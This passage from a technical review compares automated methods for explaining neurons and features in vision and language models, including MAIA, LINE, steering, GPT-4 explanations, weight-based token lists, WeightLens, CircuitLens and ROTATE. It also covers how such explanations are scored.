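In a test, MAIA described 100 units from each of three networks: ResNet-152, DINO (a vision transformer trained without labels), and a convolutional version of CLIP. MILAN described the same units from their exemplars, and eight interpretability researchers used MAIA's tools to describe a quarter of them.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the scoring in *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-4 turns each description into prompts for seven pictures that should excite the unit and seven that should have no particular effect. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 then chooses from the whole pool the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least. If the description is good, the pictures from the best-fitting prompts should excite the unit. The table gives the mean activation for the best-fitting pictures, then for the worst-fitting ones.

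| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers with MAIA's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
| DINO | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 2.75 / −0.55 |
| CLIP | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

(The DINO row is calculated from the results for each layer, because the published averages for MAIA and the researchers don't match them.)

MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes mostly from later layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, the mean for the best-fitting pictures is 5.41 with MILAN and 7.10 with MAIA. In the earlier parts of that network, the two never differ by more than 0.05. The researchers reached 2.59 in the third block, where both automatic methods scored 1.28, so MAIA may have missed something there, although the researchers described fewer units.

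How much of the improvement comes from the experiments? The team ran MAIA with exemplars alone on a quarter of the units, and compared the results with those from two image generators:

| Network | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

On ResNet-152, pictures from Stable Diffusion barely helped, while pictures from the more capable DALL-E 3 helped considerably, so the quality of the pictures limits how good an experiment can be.

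Since nobody knows the correct description of a real hidden unit, the team also built synthetic units whose behaviour they specified in advance. An object detector finds whatever a phrase names, a segmentation model outlines it, and the synthetic unit returns the outlined region with a score for how well the region matches the phrase. Some units respond to one thing, some to either of two things, and others to one thing only when a second is present, such as grass when there is a dog.

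Crowd workers saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the better match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73 percent of trials and to a researcher's in 53 percent. They preferred the researchers' descriptions to MILAN's in 83 percent. The test leaves out the kinds of unit that are hardest to describe, because the detector can't imitate an edge detector or a unit that responds to the spoke pattern shared by petals and bicycle wheels.

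MAIA also helped make an image classifier less dependent on backgrounds. The team trained a ResNet-18 to recognize four dog breeds from pictures in which each breed usually had its own type of background. They selected 50 informative units in the last layer and asked MAIA which ones responded to a single breed whatever the background. To test a unit, MAIA often generated pictures of all four breeds in several settings. It kept 22 units, and a classifier trained on only these reached 83.7 percent accuracy on test pictures with the backgrounds switched, compared with 73.1 percent for the original network. Choosing 22 units by a standard statistical method gave 75.7 percent. The same method gave 86.5 percent when it had a small set of pictures with balanced backgrounds, which MAIA never received.

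Some of MAIA's failures come from its tools. Stable Diffusion sometimes gives an attribute to the wrong object, and the image editor handles unusual changes poorly, such as turning a person into a vase. The editor is also bad at removing things, so MAIA is instructed to replace them instead. The other failures come from MAIA's reasoning. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated the unit more than any exemplar had, and it adopted an overly specific description without testing anything else. The team concludes that a person still has to watch for confirmation bias and for conclusions drawn from too few pictures.

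MAIA's instructions may encourage this mistake. They are to find the concepts that "maximally activate" the unit, and to revise hypotheses only when a picture gives a higher activation than before. A picture that fits the current hypothesis but doesn't activate the unit is at least as informative, yet it wouldn't lead to a revision under this rule.

Drawing on work by Huang and colleagues, Atkinson and Feucht object more generally that a description that predicts a unit's activations may still be wrong about the unit's role in the network. They want tests that intervene on the unit itself, such as ablation. MAIA's experiments change only the image. The dog-breed task comes closer to such a test because it measures what a classifier can do with the selected units.

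### LINE: proposing a phrase and keeping score

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) reduces the loop to two models. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, proposes phrases, and an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures for each. A phrase's score is the neuron's mean activation on those pictures. The language model receives only a list of phrases with their scores, not the pictures, and LINE doesn't use weights or gradients.

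The list starts with ten ImageNet class names, five whose photographs activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. In each of ten rounds, the language model looks for what the high-scoring phrases have in common and proposes a new one. Finally, it writes one phrase that sums up the top three, and LINE returns the highest-scoring phrase on the list.

Zaigrajew and colleagues give the full record for neuron 1255 in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50 trained to recognize scenes. The best starting phrases were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62).

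| Round | Phrase | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The final answer, "weightlifting", scores well above every starting phrase. After round 3, the model proposed only phrases about bars and weights, and three of its ten proposals were already on the list. The search never explained why pool tables excite the neuron. The neuron might have a second meaning, or it might respond to something that gyms and games rooms share. Pictures of an empty gym and of a person lifting weights outdoors would help to decide between these explanations, but LINE has no step for choosing pictures that separate two explanations.

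Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect, but not with MAIA. They used 100 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks, including two vision transformers. One score, an AUC, compares the neuron's response to generated pictures with its response to random photographs. Another, a correlation, uses only photographs and compares the neuron's activations with an image-text model's estimate of how well each photograph fits the description.

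| | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| Best starting phrase, without the loop | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE has an advantage on the AUC because it searches for phrases whose generated pictures excite the neuron, and the test rewards the same thing using the same generator. When LINE used a different generator, its AUC fell to 0.93, which is still the highest. (A software fault lowered the figures for Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformers.)

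In the second row's comparison, the loop supplied the winning phrase for about a quarter of the neurons and raised the AUC by 0.05, but it barely changed the correlation. On both transformers, the correlation was slightly higher without the loop. Choosing the phrase with the highest mean activation may favour what excites the neuron most over what excites it moderately. Consistent with this explanation, joining the three best phrases into one description raised the correlation from 0.057 to 0.097 on the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet.

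The starting list can also cause the search to miss a concept. LINE failed to find a feature for graduation attire, apparently because none of the ImageNet classes it began with were related to graduation attire.

In a separate check, Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object LINE had named from real photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation almost to zero. In other cases the editor left part of the object behind or changed something else, and some edited pictures had a different resolution, which can lower the activation by itself. A fall in activation is therefore better evidence that the neuron responds to the named object if removing an unrelated object of similar size from the same photograph has little effect.

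### Switching on a feature in front of an empty picture

MAIA and LINE change the image and record the unit's activation. Ferrando and colleagues instead change the network's internal state and ask a language model what it sees, and they explain SAE features rather than single units.

In the simplest version of their method, the model's vision encoder receives a plain white picture while the experimenters steer it with the feature's decoder vector $d_i$, which changes the residual stream $r(p)$ at every position $p$:

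$$r'(p) = r(p) + \alpha\, d_i$$

They choose the strength $\alpha$ using a separate set of 500 features. The rest of the model runs as usual, and the language model describes the picture as though the feature's content were in it. This takes one run per feature and needs no collection of photographs. When they added random vectors of the same length instead, the descriptions scored much worse, so the descriptions depend on the feature, not just on the language model and the white picture.

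Steering alone had the lowest AUROC for both models, but on Gemma 3 its descriptions matched the location of the active regions as well as descriptions from masked exemplars did. Steering descriptions improved steadily as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Exemplar-based descriptions tended to score better when steering had independently produced a similar description, so agreement between the two methods is also useful.

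Exemplars and steering seem to make different mistakes. For one feature, exemplars produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of dense, intertwining branches with small dark berries. The bird was in the exemplars but wasn't what the feature responded to. Giving the model both exemplars and steering produced "Flowering tree branch". Combining them doesn't remove the bias towards animals, however. In the count over 300 features, heatmaps on Gemma 3 led to 125 descriptions of backgrounds as animals, and adding steering reduced this only to 116. Adding steering to masked exemplars reduced the number from 23 to 12. Steering alone scores zero by definition, because the count uses its background descriptions as the correct answers.

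Steering probably has its own bias. It adds the vector at every position, so a feature that normally responds to one small object becomes active across the whole image, which might make it look like a feature for textures or scenes. Ferrando and colleagues do find that steering is particularly good at revealing low-level features such as repeating patterns, though they regard this as a strength.

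Unlike MAIA, the method tests how the language model interprets a feature once it is active, not what activates it. It could also be applied to a single transformer neuron by replacing $d_i$ with the neuron's outgoing weights $v_i$, but the published results cover only features.

### What the weights could add: a prediction to test

If a plain round shape nearby stopped a unit from responding to wheels, all of these systems would probably miss it. MAIA and LINE search for images that raise the activation, and steering shows what the feature adds when it is on. MAIA could generate a wheel next to a plate, but nothing in particular would lead it to try a plate before a chair or a cat.

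The incoming weights would supply that reason. In the invented wheel example, the edge and the wheel contribute 0.69 together, and the round-shape unit has a weight of −0.5. The unit should therefore fall silent once the activation $x$ of the round-shape unit is high enough:

$$0.69 - 0.5\,x \le 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x \ge 1.38$$

From the weights, we can predict how strongly a plate should inhibit the unit and at which position. If an experimenter makes the plate gradually more visible, each 0.1 increase in the round-shape unit's activation should lower this unit's activation by 0.05, until this unit reaches zero when the round-shape unit is at 1.38. A cube of the same size in the same place would serve as a control.

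If the unit does stop responding, the reason may be that the plate covered part of the wheel, not that it activated the round-shape unit. To check, the experimenter can keep the same picture and set the round-shape unit's activation to zero. If the sum returns to 0.69, the inhibition came through that one weight. If it stays low, the edit must have changed something else.

In AlexNet's conv4, the effect of a given upstream activation on the sum can be calculated, but the upstream unit's label is uncertain and needs testing. If a picture of a plate doesn't activate the "round plain shape" unit, the label is wrong or too broad, and the experimenter can look for what does activate that unit before adding an exception to the description. MAIA's library has no function that returns weights, but one that listed a unit's strongest negative inputs, with their labels and exemplars, would fit its design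 and give it specific pictures to try.

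## How neurons of language models are explained, and where images differ

Researchers have described single components of language models with and without evidence from the weights, and scored the results. This comparison is still missing for image models.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An embedding matrix $E$ turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through the same parts as in a vision transformer, with one residual-stream vector per token instead of one per patch. The neurons are again the hidden units of the MLP blocks. An unembedding matrix $U$ converts the final vector into a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model is to produce it next. Both ends of the network therefore connect to a list of tokens.

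### From activations to a description, and back

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-2 XL processes many text excerpts. The researchers record the neuron's activation on every token and select the excerpts that excite it most.
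2. GPT-4, as the explainer, receives these excerpts as pairs of tokens and activations and writes a short explanation.
3. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the explanation and a text without activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Here is an invented neuron with two candidate explanations:

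| | Put | the | milk | in | the | fridge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| Predicted from "cold places" | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Predicted from "food and drink" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

Both explanations predict activity on the right two tokens, but only the first predicts which of them activates the neuron more. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so predictions half as large would score the same. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) applies this kind of scoring to image models.

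An explanation could score highly because of wording that GPT-4 can use but people can't. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

They also describe a stricter score, which measures whether the simulated activations can stand in for the real ones inside GPT-2:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{simulated activations})}{D(\text{mean activation})}$$

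$D$ is the average change in GPT-2's next-token probabilities when the values in brackets replace the neuron's real activations. If the simulated values change the output by 0.02 and the neuron's mean changes it by 0.05, the score is 0.6. This score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

The choice of text also affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain few activations to predict. The team therefore also scored explanations on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts.

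OpenAI's summary reports more than 1,000 neurons (about one in 300) with explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and GPT-4's were worse than those written by people. Scores also fell sharply for neurons in larger models. Atkinson and Feucht give an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 on the mixed text. OpenAI's team also searched that layer for directions that are easy to explain, by repeatedly explaining a direction and adjusting it to fit the simulator's predictions. These directions averaged 0.718, though the search directly optimizes what the score measures.

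Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation raised the scores. But even a high-scoring explanation describes only which texts activate the neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. This neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences.

The published explanations rest on activations, but the team did experiment with weights. They tested baselines that use the weights between tokens and neurons, and they built tools for viewing the connections between neurons. For an earlier neuron $j$ and a later neuron $i$, they define the connection strength as

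$$v_j \cdot (g \odot u_i)$$

where $v_j$ holds the outgoing weights, $u_i$ the incoming weights, and $g$ the learned scale of the normalization step before the later neuron's MLP block. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. This is the product of outgoing and incoming weights from the vision transformer, with part of the rescaling step put back in.

### Reading weights as lists of tokens

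A neuron with activation $a$ adds $a v$ to the residual stream. If we ignore the final normalization and any changes later layers make to this vector, it raises the logit of token $t$ by $a\,(v \cdot U_t)$, where $U_t$ is the token's column in the unembedding matrix. Vocabulary projection computes $v \cdot U_t$ for every token and lists the tokens with the highest values, which the neuron promotes, and those with the lowest, which it suppresses. Projecting the incoming weights onto the embedding matrix gives a similar list of tokens that activate the neuron.

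In an invented model, each vector has two numbers, and each token has the same vector at the input and the output. The neuron has incoming weights (2, 0) and outgoing weights (0, 1.5).

| Token | Vector | Match with incoming weights | Match with outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| apologize | (1.0, 0.2) | 2.0 | 0.30 |
| sorry | (0.8, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| for | (0.1, 1.0) | 0.2 | 1.50 |
| fish | (−0.5, −0.3) | −1.0 | −0.45 |

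Words of apology activate this neuron, and it promotes "for". An explainer that received only the activating words would probably write "apologies" and miss that the neuron promotes "for".

The LessWrong forum post *we found an neuron in gpt 2* describes a neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting the word "an". The neuron's weights match the vector for "an", and the researchers found other neurons that predict one particular token by looking for the same kind of match. In the comments, they explain that they used the dot product because it gives the neuron's effect on the logits. They acknowledge that it omits how strongly the neuron is likely to fire, which they might estimate from its incoming weights. Ranking AlexNet units by raw weight also omits how strongly each unit is likely to fire.

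Vocabulary projection works only where the residual stream still resembles token embeddings or already resembles the output. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) therefore studies an early and a middle layer of Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output, and middle-to-late layers of Llama 3.1, which uses two different matrices.

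Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted how often the resulting lists make sense for SAE features in three language models. They chose features over neurons partly because Bills and colleagues' attempts to explain GPT-2's neurons by the next token had generally done worse than the baseline. An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream. One decoder vector in Gemma 2 gives a list that includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Another gives the word "your" in several languages.

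Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the projection was concentrated on a few tokens. About 24 percent of features in the smaller Gemma model and 26 percent in the larger one had a coherent output list, averaged over layers. These percentages depend on the thresholds for the three criteria. Liu and Deng set each threshold at the median of one layer, so half of that layer's features met each criterion by construction. Their classification does agree well with the judgement of a language model that wasn't shown the results (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

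In Llama 3.1, almost no features in the first layers have a coherent output list, but more than half do in the last layer. Coherent input lists are common in the first layers and nearly disappear after the first third of the network. A method that uses only the output would therefore explain few of Llama's early features.

Features without coherent lists of tokens can still have a specific function. Some determine which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights and set them to zero one at a time. Zeroing a feature that affects a token's query, the vector compared against earlier tokens, typically changed attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as zeroing a comparable feature, depending on the layer and model. Neither a list of tokens nor a summary of activating texts would reveal this function.

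Liu and Deng's main experiments test whether token lists predict the effect of ablation, but don't compare the lists with activation-based explanations. Removing a feature with a coherent list changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a comparable feature without one. Ablation subtracts the vector that produced the list, so a large effect was likely, and the result mainly shows that later layers don't cancel it.

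### Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence

An explainer can also receive the token list alongside the activating texts. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) studied this. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, descriptions based on both sources outperformed those based on either alone. Liu and Deng report that Gur-Arieh and colleagues left out the match between encoder and embedding because it scored worse in their pipeline. The benefit therefore seems to come from information about what a feature promotes.

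The interpretability platform Neuronpedia (2025) adopted the idea in May 2025, when it modified OpenAI's explainer prompt to include the tokens whose logits a neuron or feature raises most.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, go further and use the connections between features. They work with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder takes the layer's input and predicts its output. An earlier feature $j$ with activation $a_j$ and decoder vector $d_j$ contributes

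$$a_j\,(d_j \cdot e_i)$$

to a later feature $i$ with encoder vector $e_i$. The part in brackets is fixed by training, so the formula has the same form as a contribution in AlexNet, an activation times a weight.

The WeightLens method uses only the fixed part to find candidate words. It first looks for tokens whose embeddings match the feature's encoder exceptionally well, by at least four standard deviations in GPT-2. It then adds the tokens of earlier features that have exceptionally strong connections to this one. Finally, it runs the candidates through the model and keeps those that activate the feature. The remaining tokens become the description, so the method needs neither a text collection nor an explainer model.

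WeightLens relies on upstream labels, as an explanation of an AlexNet unit does, but its final step can remove a wrong token because the language model can process that token directly. To check the label "wheel" in the same way, a vision method first has to find or generate a picture of a wheel, which will also contain other things.

The final step also shows how many features have no simple trigger word. WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma 2 and 25.4 percent in Llama 3.2. Coverage drops in the middle layers of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, where many features depend on context.

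Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens descriptions with activation-based ones on about 250 features per layer. They had a language model generate texts from each description and tested whether those texts activated the feature. WeightLens generally did better on this test, but the activation-based descriptions did better on "purity", which measures whether a feature stays inactive on unrelated texts. A list of trigger words can be correct and still omit other things that activate the feature. When WeightLens found no valid description, the activation-based descriptions also tended to be poor, so both methods work well on many of the same features.

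CircuitLens is designed for features that depend on context. It starts from activating texts, calculates which earlier tokens contributed to the activation through attention, and hides the rest of the text. It can also mark the later words that the feature helped the model produce. The explainer then receives a short pattern instead of a whole passage.

One feature in Gemma 2 activates on nouns that have no obvious connection. The tokens that contribute to its activation include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggests that the feature responds when a text refers back to something already mentioned. Another feature activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, but mainly helps produce phrases such as "the basis of".

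CircuitLens also groups a feature's activating texts by what caused the activation. If earlier features A, B and C contributed in one text, and B, C and D in another, the texts share two of four causes, so their similarity is 0.5. The explainer describes each group separately and then merges the descriptions. An image version could separate pictures in which a unit responds to wheels from pictures in which it responds to clocks, even if the pictures look alike.

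CircuitLens with 24 million tokens of text was competitive with, and sometimes better than, activation-based methods that used far more text. It did best with 2.3 billion tokens. Adding the words from WeightLens made the results less dependent on the amount of text. All methods scored poorly at predicting a feature's effect on the output, probably because the model can compensate for a change in one feature.

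### Splitting one neuron's weights into several directions

Transcoders and SAEs replace neurons with features, while ROTATE, a method by Avrahamy and colleagues, keeps the neuron and splits its weight vector into parts, each associated with a coherent set of tokens. Splitting the vector requires no text.

It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a distribution is dominated by a few extreme values. If one token in 100 has a logit of 10 and the others have zero, the kurtosis is about 98, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Neurons that other researchers had linked to a single concept tend to have high kurtosis when projected onto the vocabulary. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one language model, and 95% in another.

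Starting from a weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a direction $v$ that minimizes

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(vU)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards directions that affect a few tokens strongly. The rest of the expression penalizes directions that differ too much from the neuron's own, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. After finding a direction, ROTATE masks the tokens responsible for it and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues call these directions vocabulary channels.

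The team used ablation to test whether a channel matters to the neuron, since the masks and the penalty don't guarantee that it does. They assigned each activating text to the channel that matched it best and removed one channel from the incoming weights. This brought the activation close to zero on texts assigned to that channel and barely changed it on the others. A neuron with several meanings can therefore have separable parts in its weights.

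Only the search for channels works without data. To describe each channel, the team gave a language model the channel's top 50 tokens and the text examples that activated it most.

The team compared the channels with SAE features that align with the neuron's weights. They gave the language model both tokens and examples for the SAE features too, so the difference in scores comes from the choice of directions. One score is the share of descriptions from which another model could write texts that activate the neuron more than neutral texts do. The other is how often a judge could match an activating text to the right description out of five.

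| | Llama 3.1, layer 18 | Llama 3.1, layer 22 | Gemma 2, layer 4 | Gemma 2, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts activate the neuron, ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Texts activate the neuron, SAE features | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Texts activate the neuron, random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Judge finds the match, ROTATE | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Judge finds the match, SAE features | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
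| Judge finds the match, chance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A simpler way to split the weights is to take the top tokens of the ordinary projection, mask them, and take the next ones. This scored at or below chance on Gemma 2, so a neuron's raw token list is not a reliable substitute for a proper decomposition, at least when the neuron has several meanings.

The team merged the channel descriptions into one description of the whole neuron and compared it with those from two other methods on 150 Llama neurons. A judge saw a text that activated the neuron and chose the better explanation. ROTATE won 63 to 69 percent of the comparisons against an elaborate method based on activating texts, when the judge saw texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation. The second method, proposed by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, gave a single explainer the top 20 texts and the neuron's token list. ROTATE beat it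 on moderately activating texts, but the two nearly tied on the top 100.

Avrahamy and colleagues attribute the advantage to the weights, which don't favour the strongest activations. This is plausible, but ROTATE's descriptions also draw on separate examples for up to 50 channels, while the activation-based explainer was given only 20 texts. Some of the gain could therefore come from more varied examples. One could test this by giving the activation-based explainer a larger sample that includes moderately activating texts.

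### What changes when the input is an image

**A neuron's average activation can be tabulated for every token, but not for every possible image patch.** GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and Bills and colleagues used such a table as a baseline. A 16 × 16 colour patch holds 768 numbers, and two photographs will hardly ever contain exactly the same patch.

This difference follows from the architecture. Even with named inputs, WeightLens found no valid trigger words for most features in Gemma and Llama. The advantage of text is large near the input and output of the network and much smaller in the middle. The lack of named inputs may therefore matter less for a conv4 unit than for a conv1 unit.

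**A language model's vocabulary covers more concepts than an image classifier's list of classes.** In a vision transformer trained as a classifier, multiplying a neuron's outgoing weights by the final class weights gives a list of the classes it promotes. But ImageNet has no class for beaks, so a neuron that detects beaks would get a list of birds. A language model has tokens for beaks, birds and colours. AlexNet has no residual stream, so this multiplication works only for its last hidden layer.

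Bykov and colleagues tested class weights on one network, a ResNet18, and found that a unit for Chinese text supports the class "carton". A larger set of output labels may give better descriptions of vision units, but no experiment seems to have tested this by varying the number of classes.

**A text explainer can quote what activates a neuron, because its input and output are both text.** For one neuron, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives the explanation "words ending in 'amy'", which leaves little room for misunderstanding. A vision explainer has to turn shapes and textures into words, either through a captioner or inside a model that accepts images. Anything it fails to describe is missing from the explanation. For example, Bai and colleagues expect their caption-based method to miss contrast patterns.

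An explanation can still be wrong when the neuron's input is also text. When GPT-4 received a different style of prompt for the same neuron, it wrote "adjectives related to texture", presumably because of words such as "creamy" and "foamy". This explanation was rated 2.6, against 4.2 for the one about the ending. GPT-4 had described something that accompanied the real trigger, as a vision explainer does when it describes the scene around an active region. Translating images into words probably adds further errors, but nobody has measured how many. Measuring this would require units that respond to the same concept in both images and text.

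In the text pipeline, every token comes with its own activation, so the explainer can identify exactly which word excited the neuron. An image has no natural units like words, so the researcher has to choose how to mark the active region. Ferrando and colleagues found in their tests that this choice affects the description.

Text and images differ most when the vision model is a convolutional network, where the active region has a known boundary but no natural division into objects. In transformers, the problem is partly the same for text and images, because attention moves information between patches as it does between tokens. The calculation that CircuitLens uses to trace contributions through attention heads could therefore also select patches for a vision explainer, though published tests cover only language models.

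**CLIP makes outgoing directions partly readable.** It embeds images and text in the same space, which gives these directions something like a vocabulary. Gentile and colleagues used this to describe CLIP's attention heads. But researchers choose the phrases in that vocabulary, while a language model's tokens are part of the network itself. CLIP's image network still takes pixels as input, so its incoming weights can't be translated into words in a comparable way. CLIP would therefore have a counterpart to WeightLens's list of promoted tokens, but not to its list of trigger words.

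### Neurons that process images inside language models

Two studies of language models that receive images help separate the effects of the input from those of the output. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues connected an image encoder to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They trained a single linear layer to convert the encoder's output into vectors that GPT-J could take as input, and left GPT-J unchanged. The combined system could caption images.

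The converted vectors did not correspond to words that described the picture. The translation happened deeper in GPT-J, where the researchers found neurons that respond to particular visual content and promote matching words. They located these neurons by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of a caption word's logit, and used vocabulary projection to identify the words the neurons promote. Ablating these neurons systematically changed the captions.

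The outgoing weights of these neurons can be read as words even though the input is an image, because GPT-J still outputs tokens from a vocabulary. The researchers had to examine image regions to find out what activates the neurons, which is as hard to describe as in any image model. This supports the view that the readability of a language model's output doesn't depend on text input.

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA, a model trained on both images and text. The team recorded how its neurons respond to visual tokens, which represent image patches, and to text tokens. Some neurons respond to only one kind of token and others to both. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the team built an activation simulator to check the explanations of visual neurons.

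The study relies on activations, so it doesn't show whether weights would improve the explanations. LLaVA would be suitable for testing this because its visual neurons write into a residual stream that is eventually projected onto a vocabulary. An explainer could receive each neuron's top image regions with or without the tokens the neuron promotes, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did for text.

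## Scoring explanations in images and in text

To find out whether weights improve a description, researchers need a way to score descriptions. They can ask people, use units whose correct description they already know, predict activations from the description, or generate pictures from it.

### Human ratings and units with known answers

The most common test is to show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures recall, the share of the unit's strongly activating images that the description fits. In the paper's example, a unit responds only to pets, and the test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Pet" and "animal" both fit the two dogs and the cat, so both get a perfect score, even though "animal" also fits the three images that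 don't activate the unit.

Precision is the share of images fitting the description that excite the unit. It is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", but it is also 1 for "dog", which is too narrow. Only a score that penalizes both too broad and too narrow descriptions picks out "pet". Intersection over union, for example, gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Oikarinen and colleagues know of no study with human raters that used such a score. One reason is that people would have to check many images that neither excite the unit nor show the concept.

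Output units and synthetic units like MAIA's have known correct descriptions, though they may be easier to describe than real hidden units. They can also be used to check a scoring method, because a good method should score the true description above false ones.

### How much the strongest activations account for

Judging a description by the images that activate a unit most would be less of a problem if those images accounted for most of what the unit does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng tested whether they do, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They set each channel to zero in turn and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. Then they ranked the images by the channel's mean activation and calculated the share of the total absolute change that came from the top-ranked images.

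| Top images included | First layer | Last block | All units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (the number MILAN uses) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 (the number CLIP-Dissect uses) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 2.74% | 13.59% | 10.22% |
| 5,000 | 12.42% | 39.38% | 31.42% |
| 25,000 | 55.23% | 84.55% | 77.46% |

If every image mattered equally, the top 15 would account for 0.03 percent of the effect. They account for about nine times that share, but this is still only about 0.3 percent because there are so few of them.

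The exact shares depend on the choice to set units to zero. If a unit outputs about 0.5 on most images, zeroing it disturbs the network on nearly all of them. Setting it to 0.5 instead would leave ordinary images almost unaffected, so the top images would account for more of the effect. Even so, a description that fits only 15 images probably leaves out most of what the unit contributes.

### Explanations as weighted sums of concepts

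The same study proposes describing a unit by a short formula that covers its whole range of activations. The predicted activation on image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\,P(c_i \mid x)$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in the image. These probabilities come either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that scores each phrase separately, so that several can fit one image. Oikarinen and Weng calibrated SigLIP's scores on labelled ImageNet pictures, to bring them closer to what a person would say is in the image.

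They fitted the $w_i$ by regression on 70 percent of the images. To keep the formula short, they used at most ten concepts and added each one only if it raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by more than 0.02 on another 10 percent of the images. The formula for one unit in the last block of the ResNet-50 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. For an image where the probability of skis is 0.9 and the other two are zero, these terms predict an activation of 2.34. The unit also responds to dog-like animals at lower activations, which descriptions based on its top images miss.

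These concept weights, such as the 2.60 for "ski", are regression coefficients, not weights from the network. The network needn't contain a ski unit that feeds into this one. Two units with the same activations would get the same formula even if their incoming weights were entirely different.

### Simulating a vision unit with SigLIP

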